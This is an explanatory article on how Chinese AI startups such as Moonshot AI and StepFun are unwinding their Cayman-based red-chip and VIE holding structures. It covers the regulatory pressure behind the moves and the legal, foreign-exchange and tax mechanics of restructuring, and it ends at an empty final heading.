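# Chinese AI startups and the dismantling of their offshore holding companies

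## What an offshore holding structure is and why Chinese startups use one

An offshore holding company is a company registered outside mainland China, usually in the Cayman Islands, in which the founders and investors of a Chinese business hold their shares. The business, its staff and its licences stay in China, and the offshore company controls the business through subsidiaries or contracts. *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), in the business magazine Caixin, lists Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and PDD Holdings among the companies that grew under this structure. In spring 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the AI model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun and the self-driving firm DeepRoute.ai were considering or carrying out a move to direct registration in China, after the securities regulator had signalled that it would be slow to approve listings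 by companies registered abroad. The benefits they could lose by moving depend on why they used an offshore company.

### The chain of companies

Lawyers call the whole arrangement a red-chip structure. Conventus Law, a legal news site, defines it by control: the shareholders of a Chinese business set up a company abroad and through it control the business, either by owning its shares or by contract. In a typical startup the chain runs like this, from the top down:

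1. The founders, the staff share plan and the venture funds hold shares in a Cayman company. Founders often hold theirs through personal companies in the British Virgin Islands.
2. The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company, which is usually there for tax reasons and does little else.
3. The Hong Kong company owns a wholly foreign-owned enterprise (WFOE), a mainland subsidiary whose capital all belongs to the offshore group.
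4. The WFOE either owns the operating company, which employs the staff, holds the licences and runs the business, or controls it by contract. (Where it may own everything, the WFOE can be the operating company itself.)

A fund pays dollars for new shares in the Cayman company, which passes the money down to the WFOE. The WFOE converts it into renminbi and spends it in China. Any profits go back up as dividends.

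If each company in the chain owns the next, the structure is an ordinary corporate group with a parent abroad. In the other version, contracts replace the last ownership link because Chinese law stops foreigners from owning some or all of the operating company. This is the variable interest entity, or VIE, a name that comes from American accounting. *Understanding China's Variable-Interest Entities* (Winston & Strawn, 2021) explains that US standards require a company to include in its accounts any entity that it controls by means other than share ownership. This makes the arrangement useful on a stock exchange, because the Cayman company can report the operating company's revenue as its own without owning any shares in it.

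### Control by contract

In a VIE, the operating company's registered shareholders are Chinese citizens, very often the founders. They and the operating company sign a set of contracts with the WFOE, four of which are standard.

The exclusive services agreement transfers profit from the operating company to the WFOE. The operating company agrees to buy technical and consulting services only from the WFOE, for fees that can take substantially all of the operating company's profit.

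The voting proxy gives the WFOE control over shareholder decisions. According to Zeng and Bai (2012), lawyers at the firm King & Wood, it usually authorises the WFOE to vote in place of the registered shareholders, inspect the company's information, sign documents and take part in elections. The shareholders stay on the register but have very little left to do.

The call option lets the WFOE buy some or all of the registered shareholders' stakes at the lowest price Chinese law permits. If China loosened its law on foreign ownership, the offshore group could use the option to replace contractual control with ownership.

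The share pledge protects the WFOE if someone breaks the other three agreements. The registered shareholders pledge their equity to the WFOE as security, so a founder who stops co-operating risks losing the stake and cannot easily sell it to an outsider in the meantime. Some structures include more agreements. Zeng and Bai also list one under which the WFOE licenses out intellectual property in return for royalties.

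Jinxin Technology, a Chinese company that offered depositary shares to American investors, told them in its prospectus that they were buying equity in a Cayman holding company, not in its subsidiaries or the VIE, and that they might never directly hold equity in the VIE. An investor in such a company has votes and dividend rights in the Cayman company and, through it, an interest in whatever the Hong Kong company and the WFOE own. The VIE owns the licences and any other assets kept there, and its shareholders are other people. The WFOE, not the investor, holds the group's contractual claims against those shareholders.

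If a founder refused to honour the contracts, the WFOE would have to enforce them in China, even though their purpose is to give foreign investors something that China's ownership rules deny them. Ordinarily, founders' own financial interest does more than the pledge to keep them to the contracts. Jinxin's nominee shareholders also held shares in the Cayman company, as founders generally do, and taking the operating company for themselves would have wrecked the value of those shares. Even so, registered ownership can differ greatly from who supplied the money. According to Caixin, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, controls 79% of its domestic company, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent have put in more than $2.2 billion offshore.

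### The negative list

VIEs work around the ownership limits in China's negative list, the official catalogue of industries in which foreign investment is restricted or forbidden. In industries not on the list, foreigners can invest on the same terms as Chinese investors. The National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Commerce's *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)* (2024), in force since November 2024, removed the last restrictions on manufacturing but kept many on the internet sector.

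Two entries matter most to a technology startup, and the Beijing Municipal Government (2024) publishes both in English. One caps foreign ownership of value-added telecommunications services at 50%, with exceptions for e-commerce, call centres and a few others. This category includes many commercial websites and apps. The other forbids foreign investment in internet news, online publishing, online audio-visual programmes and most online cultural businesses.

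No entry names AI models. A company that only trained models and sold them to other businesses might face no ownership limit. But a public chatbot or video app may need an internet information licence, which is subject to the 50% cap. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of AI models, kept a contractual arrangement until June 2025 because some of its apps and websites needed the licence. Caixin describes generative AI as a regulatory grey area, which seems fair, since whether a limit applies depends on the product rather than the underlying technology.

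China has also been loosening the cap. In April 2024, the government announced that it would drop the foreign ownership limit on data centres, internet access and some information services in pilot areas (Xinhua, *China to lift foreign ownership limit in value-added telecom services*, 2024). By June 2026, the industry ministry had approved 166 foreign-funded companies under the scheme (China Daily, *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services*, 2026). The pilot excludes news, online publishing, internet radio and television, and online culture, so it does little for a startup whose product falls into those fields.

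### Why companies with nothing to get around went offshore too

Ownership limits only partly explain why Chinese companies put their parent abroad. ION Analytics reported in *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* that the red-chip companies waiting for clearance to list abroad in March 2026 included a grocery chain, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand. Hotpot restaurants are not on the negative list. These companies had other reasons, which AI startups share.

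The main one is the dollar fund, a venture or private equity fund that raises US dollars and has to return them to its own investors. Foreigners who buy or sell shares in a mainland company have to deal with China's controls on moving capital across its border, whereas two foreign funds can trade Cayman shares without moving money into or out of China. The difference is greatest when an investor sells its stake. A lawyer quoted by ION Analytics pointed out that a foreign investor's exit from a company incorporated in China may come under the foreign-exchange rules.

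These funds and their lawyers are also familiar with Cayman company law, which descends from English law. It lets a company issue preferred shares with negotiated terms, such as a right to be paid first in a sale, or a redemption right, which obliges the company to buy the shares back if, for example, it has not listed by an agreed date. Founders can use unequal voting shares to keep control while selling most of the company. MiniMax offered its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 as a Cayman company with weighted voting rights, and its founders' shares carry ten votes each on most questions. It still had this form in August 2026, when it sent shareholders its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Caixin also lists tax efficiency and staff share incentives as advantages. An engineer with options over Cayman shares can hope to sell the shares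 on the same foreign exchange as other shareholders.

These arrangements prepared a company for a listing in New York or Hong Kong, which was how the funds expected to get their money out. Conventus Law notes that the offshore route let companies avoid the hurdles of a mainland listing. A red-chip company that later wants to list in Shanghai or Shenzhen faces much higher thresholds for market value and revenue than a domestic company, but for most startups this was a distant concern.

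### From state firms to Sina, and a muddle over names

The structure is older than China's internet industry. Caixin traces it to the 1990s, when state-owned firms put mainland assets into holding companies and listed them in Hong Kong, which is what "red chip" originally meant.

The contractual version began with Sina, a web portal that listed on Nasdaq in 2000. Sina needed foreign money, but the rules barred foreign capital from Chinese internet firms. According to The Wire China's *China's Shell Game* (2021), Sina set up a Cayman company to take in the capital and tied it by contract to a company in China, which held the internet licence and was headed by a Chinese national. Lawyers came to call this the "Sina model" (Financier Worldwide, *VIE structure*). Alibaba used the same structure for its American listing in 2014, and by then it was the normal way to build a Chinese internet company.

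A red-chip structure is an arrangement in which an offshore company controls a mainland business, by ownership or by contract. A VIE is a red-chip structure in which the control is by contract, and many red chips are not VIEs. Usage varies, however. Lawyers often write "small red chip" for a private company's offshore structure, to distinguish it from those of the state firms. The National Law Review lists red chips and VIEs side by side, as if they were different kinds of listing, while news reports often use "VIE" for any Chinese company with a Cayman parent. The difference matters because a rule or a rumour about one may not apply to the other.

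### The alternative: an H-share listing

A Chinese company can also list in Hong Kong without an offshore parent. It first becomes a joint-stock company, the Chinese company type whose capital is divided into shares, and then sells its own shares, known as H-shares. Han Kun Law Offices' *Filing-based System For Overseas Listings (III)* (2025) calls this a direct listing. If the Cayman company lists instead, the listing is indirect.

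An H-share investor owns part of the Chinese company itself, with no chain of subsidiaries in between. The drawback is that the limits on foreign ownership apply directly. Under the notes to the negative list, a company in a field closed to foreign investment needs approval from the competent authorities before it lists abroad. Its foreign shareholders may not take part in running it, and the rules for foreign purchases of mainland securities govern the size of their holdings.

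Some of the shares also do not trade in Hong Kong from the start. The founders and early investors hold unlisted domestic shares, and the company must file to convert them into listed shares before the holders can sell them on the exchange. Cayman shares do not require this conversion.

Direct listings by mainland companies, known as H-shares, had overtaken indirect listings through offshore holding companies in Hong Kong before the pressure of 2026. Hong Kong had 38 direct and 31 indirect listings in 2024, then 102 direct and 29 indirect in 2025, according to Han Kun figures based on the regulator's data and reported by ION Analytics. Indirect US listings fell from 55 to 12 over the same period. The figures do not separate startups from older mainland companies that never had an offshore parent, so we can't tell from them how many founders changed their minds.

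### The 2023 filing rules

For a long time, lighter supervision at home was another reason to be offshore. A company planning an H-share listing needed permission from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). It applied before going to the Hong Kong exchange, received a preliminary acknowledgement that lawyers called the "little pass", and later received formal approval, according to The Legal 500's *Hong Kong legal update on the Trial Administrative Measures*. Private companies with a Cayman parent had less direct supervision from Beijing and mostly had to satisfy the foreign stock exchange, according to Han Kun Law Offices.

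Since 31 March 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023) has required a filing with the CSRC for both direct and indirect listings, ending the earlier difference between them. The listing company files in a direct listing, while in an indirect listing the offshore company designates a main operating company in China to file and be responsible for the filing.

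An offshore company counts as Chinese under Article 15 if it meets two tests. The first is financial. In the latest financial year, the Chinese business must account for more than 50% of the group's revenue, total profit, total assets or net assets, and any one of the four is enough. The second test, on place and people, is even looser. The company meets it if the main parts of its business are in China, its main premises are there, or most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or habitually live there. The CSRC applies both tests according to substance over form. A startup with its engineers in Beijing and its customers in China will meet them wherever its parent is registered. To avoid counting as Chinese, a company would have to be at 50% or less on all four financial measures, or else move its main business and premises abroad and ensure that no more than half of its senior managers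 are Chinese citizens or habitually live in China. Moving the existing managers abroad would not be enough if most of them were Chinese citizens.

The company must file within three working days after submitting its listing application abroad. The CSRC then has 20 working days to finish, counted from when the papers are complete and paused while the company supplies missing material or the CSRC consults other ministries. The CSRC can consult them when it suspects that the listing is forbidden on one of several grounds, such as danger to national security. A company that goes ahead without filing faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, and the managers responsible also face fines.

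In its notes to the rules, the CSRC described them as a lighter regime that replaced licensing with filing. That is a fair description for H-share companies, which the rules also allowed to convert unlisted shares. But filing was a new obligation for companies with a Cayman parent. The CSRC wrote that it imposed this obligation because some companies had deliberately gone around the regulators to list abroad.

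VIEs fared better under the new rules than many had feared. The Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2023) noted that the rules expressly provide for VIEs and set specific disclosure requirements for them. The CSRC said it would consult other authorities on each VIE filing, the state-run Global Times reported. By April 2026, according to Caixin, 28 of the roughly 470 overseas listings approved under the rules had been VIEs. When the rules were still a draft, Luo Zhiyu of DeHeng Law Offices told the South China Morning Post (*China's new VIE rule eases concerns about overseas IPOs*) that filing would essentially clear the way for overseas listings, but warned that companies needing a data-security or other review first would find the details vague and the precedents few.

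In 2026, the CSRC favoured Chinese parent companies over Cayman ones when handling startups' filings, although the written rules contain no such preference.

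## What The Information reported and what the three companies did next

At the end of April 2026, Jing Yang and Juro Osawa of The Information reported that Chinese startups such as Moonshot AI and DeepRoute.ai were considering giving up their partly foreign corporate structures and incorporating in China. The CSRC had signalled that it was less likely to approve listings by Chinese companies incorporated abroad. Yang and Osawa cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and warned that the regulator's stance could make it harder for startups to raise money from overseas investors.

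The Information's article came out in the week when Beijing ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. The Decoder's 1 May summary, *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures to register directly*, gives more detail. Moonshot was talking to lawyers about a restructuring. StepFun was on the list of companies considering a move, but had already started to dissolve its offshore structure, a process that takes six to twelve months.

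StepFun, in Shanghai, develops general-purpose AI models, which OPPO uses in its phones and Geely in its cars. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the Kimi models, the latest of which anyone can download. Alibaba backs DeepRoute.ai, the self-driving firm.

Some of this was already public. Reuters had written about both StepFun and Moonshot on 13 April, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), and the CSRC had said in March that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind. StepFun's restructuring was under way at least two weeks before the Manus order, so the order can't have started it, although Meta's purchase came before both the restructuring and the order. The main new facts in The Information's article were that DeepRoute.ai was also considering a move and that Moonshot had consulted lawyers.

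None of the three companies appears to have publicly confirmed that it is restructuring, and most of the available information comes from unnamed people. Official registration records provide one partial check, because they show when a mainland company becomes a joint-stock company. But they do not show whether investors have given up their shares in the Cayman company, and the reports conflict on that point.

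### StepFun

In an April story that etnet's *新股上市* (2026) dates to the 13th, Reuters cited three sources who said StepFun was unwinding its offshore structure to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. Two of them said StepFun had decided that a mainland structure suited it better because so much of its money came from the state. Its investors include funds of the Shanghai city and district governments, the venture firm Qiming and the technology group Tencent. Corporate records confirmed that the offshore structure had involved the Cayman Islands. StepFun did not respond to Reuters.

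Less than a month later, on 9 May, City News Service's *Chinese AI and Robotics Firms Accelerate IPO Plans* (2026) described StepFun's shareholding restructuring as complete. The same month, The Standard cited a report from STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, that StepFun had become a joint-stock company in late April and had dismantled its red-chip structure.

In June, ifeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that StepFun had become a joint-stock company in April, changed its registered name to match and increased its registered capital by 135%. It also reported that StepFun had dismantled its offshore structure and chosen to apply for an H-share listing through its mainland company. DoNews' column *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), published two days later, dated both the conversion and the dismantling to April.

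Reuters, however, continued to write as if the work were unfinished. On 23 November it reported that the CSRC had told law firms that red-chip companies set up after the 2023 filing rules must move their registration to China before listing abroad. The story, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*, gave StepFun as an example of a company that "had been working on shifting" its domicile back. In a 4 December story about StepFun halting its listing plans, published in The Standard as *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, Reuters wrote that the company "had been unwinding" its structure.

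These two sentences are weaker evidence than they look. The December one refers back to the April report, so it isn't evidence of StepFun's position in December. The November one cites sources but doesn't date their statements, and it may well repeat the April reporting. The Wall Street Journal treated StepFun's restructuring as already done in its November coverage of Moonshot, according to the German financial site wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*.

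Some doubt remains. The Chinese reports give much the same facts within a few weeks of each other and could share an origin. None cites a document showing that the Cayman company has lost control. The Standard also conflates two events by describing the dismantling as what turned StepFun into a joint-stock company. Conversion only changes the mainland company's legal form, and can happen while investors still hold Cayman shares. The 135% rise in registered capital is consistent with investors moving their stakes onshore, but it could also have come from converting reserves into shares.

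The timing is also a little odd. If unwinding takes six to twelve months and StepFun finished in April, it must have started by about October 2025, several months before the CSRC's public statement in March. Alternatively, StepFun may have moved unusually quickly, or it may have finished only the transfer of the main shareholdings in April, with some paperwork abroad left over. In that last case, "dismantled" and "unwinding" could both have been accurate for a while.

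StepFun probably moved its shareholders to the mainland company by the end of April or soon after. A public prospectus would probably settle the question, because it would have to explain how the company's shareholdings came about. But the listing is on hold, so there may not be a prospectus for some time.

### Moonshot

Moonshot took longer to decide. In April, three people told Reuters that the company was still weighing whether it needed to dismantle its offshore structure. According to a Wall Street Journal headline preserved in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, Moonshot might replace its Cayman company with one in China or Hong Kong. The CSRC would still have considered a Hong Kong parent offshore.

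Moonshot first sought an exemption from the regulator that would let it keep its VIE, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*. TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* says the South China Morning Post reported the same attempt. Neither account mentions a formal refusal. Both present Moonshot's change of plan as a sign that it no longer expected to get the exemption, which is an inference about what the CSRC would have done.

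On May 19, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot had emailed shareholders that week to say it would begin dismantling its red-chip structure. The South China Morning Post described a similar notice, citing its own sources. Moonshot has not published the email, but the two reports make this the best-supported step in its restructuring.

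Bloomberg described Moonshot's structure as a red chip, and the South China Morning Post called it a VIE, which is one kind of red chip. If it was a VIE, Moonshot had to end control contracts as well as move shareholders. CnTechPost also mentions a planned joint venture through which dollar funds could stay invested.

In July, Moonshot sent its investors a shareholder resolution. It asked them to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), so it doesn't show that the restructuring was complete. The same story said Moonshot had begun dismantling its offshore holding company. Moonshot did not respond to questions that Bloomberg sent outside business hours.

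On 29 July, Moonshot's mainland company changed from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, according to registration records described in KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* (2026). The conversion is consistent with reports in May, which suggested that part of the restructuring would be complete around July. KrASIA warned, however, that the mainland records were not enough to confirm whether every structural change had gone through, partly because some entries might be out of date.

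Moonshot sent investors another notice in August, about the closing date of a funding round. The trade publication International Financing Review reported that Moonshot could apply to list in August, and the company called the report inaccurate, according to Leung in *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*. That was the company's only reported public statement from this period, and it made no reported comment on its structure.

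In September, The Information published *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, a short item about a listing application that the Chinese outlet LatePost had reported. It said Moonshot "went through an overhaul" to unwind its overseas holding company, which made it sound as if the restructuring was finished and the Cayman company was gone.

Moonshot's Cayman company apparently still existed two months later. The Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was deactivating it and transferring investors' stakes to its main Chinese company. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, dates the report to 13 November. According to wallstreet-online's German summary, Moonshot was close to completing the restructuring. The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and Moonshot declined to comment on its restructuring and listing plans.

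The November account deserves more weight because it is later, focuses on the restructuring itself, and describes specific steps still in progress. The Information's sentence was background to other news, and "went through" could describe a company that had completed most of the restructuring. The mainland company had been a joint-stock company since July, so Moonshot could have applied to list in September before the transfer of its investors' stakes was finished.

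If so, Moonshot had spent about six months on the process by mid-November, counting from the email to shareholders. This is the short end of the range The Decoder gives. Moonshot's case shows why a joint-stock conversion is poor evidence that a company has finished. This matters for StepFun, because its conversion was the most concrete part of the reports that it had finished.

### DeepRoute.ai

Far less has been reported about DeepRoute.ai. The Information named it in April, and the next account was the Financial Times' June article *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures*. The newspaper reported that StepFun and a fast-food chain, Home Original Chicken, had "rushed to dismantle" their structures, while DeepRoute.ai, Moonshot and Kling, the AI video unit of the short-video company Kuaishou, were considering reincorporation in China. It attributed the claim about StepFun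 and the restaurant chain to three people familiar with the process, but gave no separate source for the claim about DeepRoute.ai, which did not respond to a request for comment.

The word "considering" may also have been out of date. The Financial Times used it for Moonshot after the company had reportedly told its shareholders that it would start dismantling its offshore holding company. DeepRoute.ai could also have been further along than the article suggested, or it could have been only taking advice.

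No later report on DeepRoute.ai's structure seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The company may have begun to unwind its offshore structure, decided against it or put off the decision, and no public evidence shows which. The description of startups as "ditching" their offshore structures is therefore not enough to count DeepRoute.ai among the companies that have moved to China.

### Kling, and what a company's own documents add

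Some companies discuss their restructuring publicly. *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026) reports that 01.AI, a Chinese AI company founded by the former Google executive Lee Kai-fu, said in July that it was aiming to list in Hong Kong in 2027 after reorganizing its offshore holding structure. Kuaishou has had to disclose much more, because listed companies must report large transactions.

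On 12 May, after media reports about a separate listing for Kling, Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026) confirmed that the company's board was assessing a preliminary proposal to restructure the business. Kuaishou had not signed any definitive agreements at that point, but it had done so by 2 July. Its *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) sets out a plan to gather the Kling business in a mainland company, Beijing Kling, in which outside investors would buy stakes directly.

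The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Beijing Kling passes its unrelated businesses to other parts of Kuaishou and buys four Beijing companies from within the group.
2. Lucky Labs, another Kuaishou company, acquires Beijing Kling, partly through a subsidiary. This makes Beijing Kling a foreign-invested enterprise, meaning a mainland company with foreign shareholders.
3. Kuaishou transfers the remaining Kling assets and contracts in stages. Once Chinese authorities have cleared the outbound investment, a subsidiary of Beijing Kling also buys the overseas operating business.

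Beijing Kling needs several permits, including a value-added telecommunications licence and the official filings that AI models and algorithms require. The foreign ownership cap generally applies to the telecommunications licence.

The parties have nine months from the latest date for the investors' payments to finish the restructuring, and investors who put up more than half of the money can agree to extend this deadline. The agreement allows up to 180 days from signing to meet the conditions for payment. If the parties use all 180 days, the restructuring could run into autumn 2027. If Beijing Kling has not bought the overseas business and obtained the necessary licence and filings within the nine months, the investors can make it buy back their stakes at the original price plus 8% simple interest a year, adjusted for dividends.

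Kling's restructuring differs from those of StepFun and Moonshot because its offshore parent stays in control. Kuaishou would remain a Cayman company listed in Hong Kong and would keep about 68% of Beijing Kling, even after the new investment and the staff share schemes. Only the company in which new investors hold their shares, and which might later list, moves to the mainland. Kuaishou's shareholders don't have to exchange their shares, whereas Moonshot has to move its existing investors out of the Cayman company.

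Kuaishou's filing also does not attribute the plan to pressure from the CSRC. Kuaishou's stated purpose is to bring in outside financing. The Financial Times placed Kling among the companies responding to Beijing's scrutiny. That may be right, given the regulator's preference for mainland companies, but it is the newspaper's interpretation, and Kuaishou has confirmed only the transaction.

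## How an offshore structure is taken apart

Unwinding an offshore structure means moving the shareholders from the Cayman company into a company registered in China, with roughly the same stakes, and then closing the companies abroad. Han Kun Law Offices' *回归之路系列（二）* (2020), one of the more detailed guides, was written for companies leaving a Cayman structure to list in Shanghai or Shenzhen. The steps are much the same for an H-share listing in Hong Kong, but some of the guide's tests apply only to the mainland exchanges, such as the rule that control of the company must not have changed for two or three years.

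### Consent and the choice of a company

The company starts with its investors, because each of them has to exchange one set of shares for another. Conventus Law advises companies to win investors' support before starting anything formal. In a VIE, early agreement also matters because the control contracts end partway through, and the offshore shareholders could then lose their hold on the operating company before they appear on its register. According to Han Kun, shareholders usually guard against this by signing a restructuring agreement, or passing a resolution that approves the whole plan, before the first transfer.

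The group then has to choose which of its mainland companies will list. If the offshore parent owns everything, this is usually the WFOE. In a VIE structure, it is more often the operating company, which holds the licences and has the business history that regulators want to see. But the WFOE can be the better choice if the law has begun to allow foreign ownership of the business since the founders set up the VIE. When Focus Media, an advertising company, began its return in 2015, foreigners could already own an advertising business outright, so its foreign shareholders could hold shares in the listing company directly.

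If an operating company buys a WFOE larger than itself, the combined business must run for a full financial year before it applies to list, under the mainland rules in Han Kun's guide. The operating company also needs enough net assets on its books to become a joint-stock company.

### Copying the shareholder register

In the simpler case, the offshore group owns the WFOE, and the WFOE is the company that will list. In a share transfer, the Hong Kong company sells its shares in the WFOE to the founders, the investors and a staff shareholding vehicle, in the proportions recorded in the Cayman company's share register.

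Founders and investors want different prices for the mainland shares. Founders put in little money at the start and want to pay as little as possible now, so they usually buy at the WFOE's paid-in capital or net asset value. Investors paid a lot for their Cayman shares, and Chinese tax offices do not usually accept that money as the cost of the mainland shares that replace them. A fund that paid $50 million for its Cayman shares and $1 million for the replacements would later be taxed as if it had invested only $1 million. Investors therefore often buy at the amount they originally invested.

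A founder may not be able to afford even a low price. Han Kun describes a company whose founder's vehicle bought 32.8% for $10, although the seller still paid tax based on net assets. At another company, the controlling shareholder agreed in 2018 to pay over ten years, with 90% of the price due in 2028.

The alternative is a capital increase, in which the WFOE issues new shares to the founders or investors. The Hong Kong company sells nothing, so it has no gain to pay tax on. But it keeps its shares, now a smaller part of the total, and somebody still has to buy them. Companies therefore combine the two methods. In one of Han Kun's cases, the controlling shareholder put 300 million yuan into the WFOE in 2018 for a 77.16% stake. Investors and staff vehicles then bought the Hong Kong company's remaining 22.84%. Conventus Law explains that the dilution reduces the taxable gain on the later sale,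 and gives the medical equipment maker Mindray as an example.

Founders' voting control has to be carried over to the mainland company along with their shares. The three founders of a company that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2019 had held 41% of its Cayman holding company and 68% of the votes, through shares with three votes each. By the time of the listing they held about 30% of the mainland company but still had 65% of the votes, through shares with five votes each.

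The copying does not always have to be complete. One company applied to list in Shenzhen after bringing only its controlling shareholder back onshore, while its Hong Kong company still held 49.34%. Reviewers rejected the application in 2017, partly because they were not sure who controlled the company. The company applied again with the Hong Kong stake down to 25.35%, and the CSRC approved the listing in 2020. Foreign shareholders could thus keep their stakes through a Hong Kong company as long as control was clearly in China. It is unclear whether the CSRC would accept the same arrangement from an AI startup listing in Hong Kong in 2026.

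### The two routes out of a VIE

In a VIE, the founders are already the registered shareholders of the operating company, usually with far more of it on paper than they own in the Cayman company. If the operating company is to list, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The investors, or their mainland affiliates, buy shares in the operating company or subscribe for new ones, until its register matches the Cayman one.
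2. The parties end the control contracts and cancel the registration of the share pledge, before the register changes or at the same time.
3. The operating company buys the WFOE from the Hong Kong company. The WFOE, which used to control the operating company, becomes its subsidiary.
4. The Hong Kong company passes the price up to the Cayman company, which uses it to buy back its own shares.

The third step, buying the WFOE, is mainly a way to get money out of China, but it also keeps the WFOE's staff and assets in the group and has a tax advantage described below. It is optional, and if the WFOE has a history of compliance problems, the operating company can buy only its assets. Han Kun lists companies that sent the money abroad differently. Kingnet's operating company bought the Hong Kong company, while Giant Network's operating company subscribed for new shares in the Cayman company, which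 used the proceeds to buy out the foreign investors. Both methods count as Chinese investment abroad and need official filings or approvals, so buying the WFOE is usually easier.

If the WFOE is the company that will list, the founders and investors take shares in it, as they would in a structure without a VIE. The WFOE then has to take over the operating company's business by buying that company's shares or assets with cash or its own shares, and the licences have to move too. This works only if the law lets a company with foreign shareholders hold those licences.

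### How the money goes round

In a hypothetical example, a startup's Cayman company owns the whole business through a Hong Kong company and a WFOE, with no VIE. A dollar fund has invested $120 million and a Chinese internet group $80 million, and all $200 million passed through the Hong Kong company into the WFOE as paid-in capital. The business is now worth $1 billion, and the shareholders buy the WFOE from the Hong Kong company at that price.

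| Shareholder | Share of the Cayman company before | Share of the Chinese company after | Pays in ($ million) | Gets back ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 45%, through a British Virgin Islands company | 45%, directly | 450 | 414 |
| Dollar fund | 30% | 30%, through its own Hong Kong company | 300 | 276 |
| Internet group | 15%, through an offshore subsidiary | 15%, through a mainland subsidiary | 150 | 138 |
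| Staff | 10%, through an option plan | 10%, through a partnership | 100 | 92 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 920 |

The Hong Kong company's cost is $200 million, so its gain is $800 million, on which it owes 10% tax, or $80 million. It sends the remaining $920 million to the Cayman company as a dividend or loan repayment. The Cayman company uses all of it to buy back its shares and can then close. The shareholders own the same percentages as before but are together $80 million poorer because of the tax.

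The shareholders also need to find $1 billion for a short time. The dollar fund needs $300 million to get $276 million back, and it may have promised most of its money to other companies. According to Caixin, companies handle this problem with bridge loans and circular deals. With a bridge loan, a bank or another lender covers the payment for some weeks and is repaid from the buyback. In a circular deal, the shareholders could send $100 million round ten times instead of $1 billion once, buying a tenth of the WFOE each time and topping up the sum after each round to cover the tax.

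Sometimes no cash has to move. At one company in Han Kun's guide, the foreign investors owed the offshore company the price of their new mainland shares, and the offshore company owed them the same amount for their old ones. The two sides offset the debts. When the securities regulator asked whether this broke the foreign-exchange rules, the company answered that both sides were foreign and no money had crossed the border. It had still paid the tax on the sale.

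A lower price reduces both the cash the shareholders have to raise and the tax on the Hong Kong company's gain. If the shareholders in the invented example buy the WFOE at its paid-in capital, they need only $200 million and the Hong Kong company makes no gain. If the founders and staff pay their share of paid-in capital but the investors pay what they originally invested, the total price is $310 million, the gain is $110 million and the tax is $11 million.

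For the dollar fund, however, a low price mostly postpones the tax. Suppose the fund later sells its 30% for $600 million and pays 10% on the gain. If it bought in at full value, its share of the tax on unwinding was $24 million and it owes another $30 million on the sale. If it bought in at paid-in capital, it paid nothing on unwinding and owes $54 million on the sale. The total is $54 million either way, but the fund will usually prefer to pay later, when it has the cash from the sale and knows the gain is real.

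A tax office can treat a sale between related companies as if the price had been higher than the one the shareholders set. KPMG's *红筹架构好拆吗* (2020) describes a technology company whose founders had sold it at a low price to their own Hong Kong company when they built the offshore structure. When they wanted it back, they had to work out whether the old price needed adjusting, whether their original cost would still count, and what price to use for the return. KPMG thinks such questions have no standard answer and that a company should settle them with the tax office in advance.

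### Checking the tax rates

Caixin reported three taxes on unwinding an offshore structure: a 10% withholding tax, possibly another 10% on indirect transfers, and 20% on founders' income. All three rates are consistent with the tax rules, but the taxes apply to different taxpayers and may not all be due.

A foreign company with no establishment in China pays the 10% tax in the example on the price of its Chinese shares minus their cost, unless a tax treaty sets better terms, according to Han Kun's *外商投资企业股权转让中的税务与外汇问题浅析*. Dividends to a foreign company are also taxed at 10%. This can fall to 5% for a shareholder in Hong Kong that proves it is the real beneficiary of the money, according to *外籍人士及移民家庭如何投资中国并获取免税优惠* by Wang Xu of the law firm Dacheng (2026). The dividend rate will matter little to a startup that has never made a profit.

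The second 10% comes from a tax rule called Bulletin 7. If a foreign shareholder sells shares in an offshore company that owns a Chinese business, and the arrangement has no reasonable commercial purpose, the tax office can treat the sale as a direct sale of the Chinese business. A Cayman buyback can fall under this rule because the investors are selling shares in a company that owns Chinese assets. But if the Cayman company sells the WFOE before the buyback, it no longer owns anything in China, and Han Kun concludes that the rule no longer applies.

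The 20% is the individual income tax on gains from selling property, including shares. Han Kun's article gives this rate for foreign individuals, and it is the same for Chinese residents. This tax could be the most painful of the three. In the example, the founders receive $414 million for Cayman shares that cost them almost nothing, so they could owe about $83 million. But they have already spent more than $414 million on their new shares. Founders therefore have a strong reason to want a low price, even when their investors would like a higher one.

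### Staff options, exchange registration and the new company form

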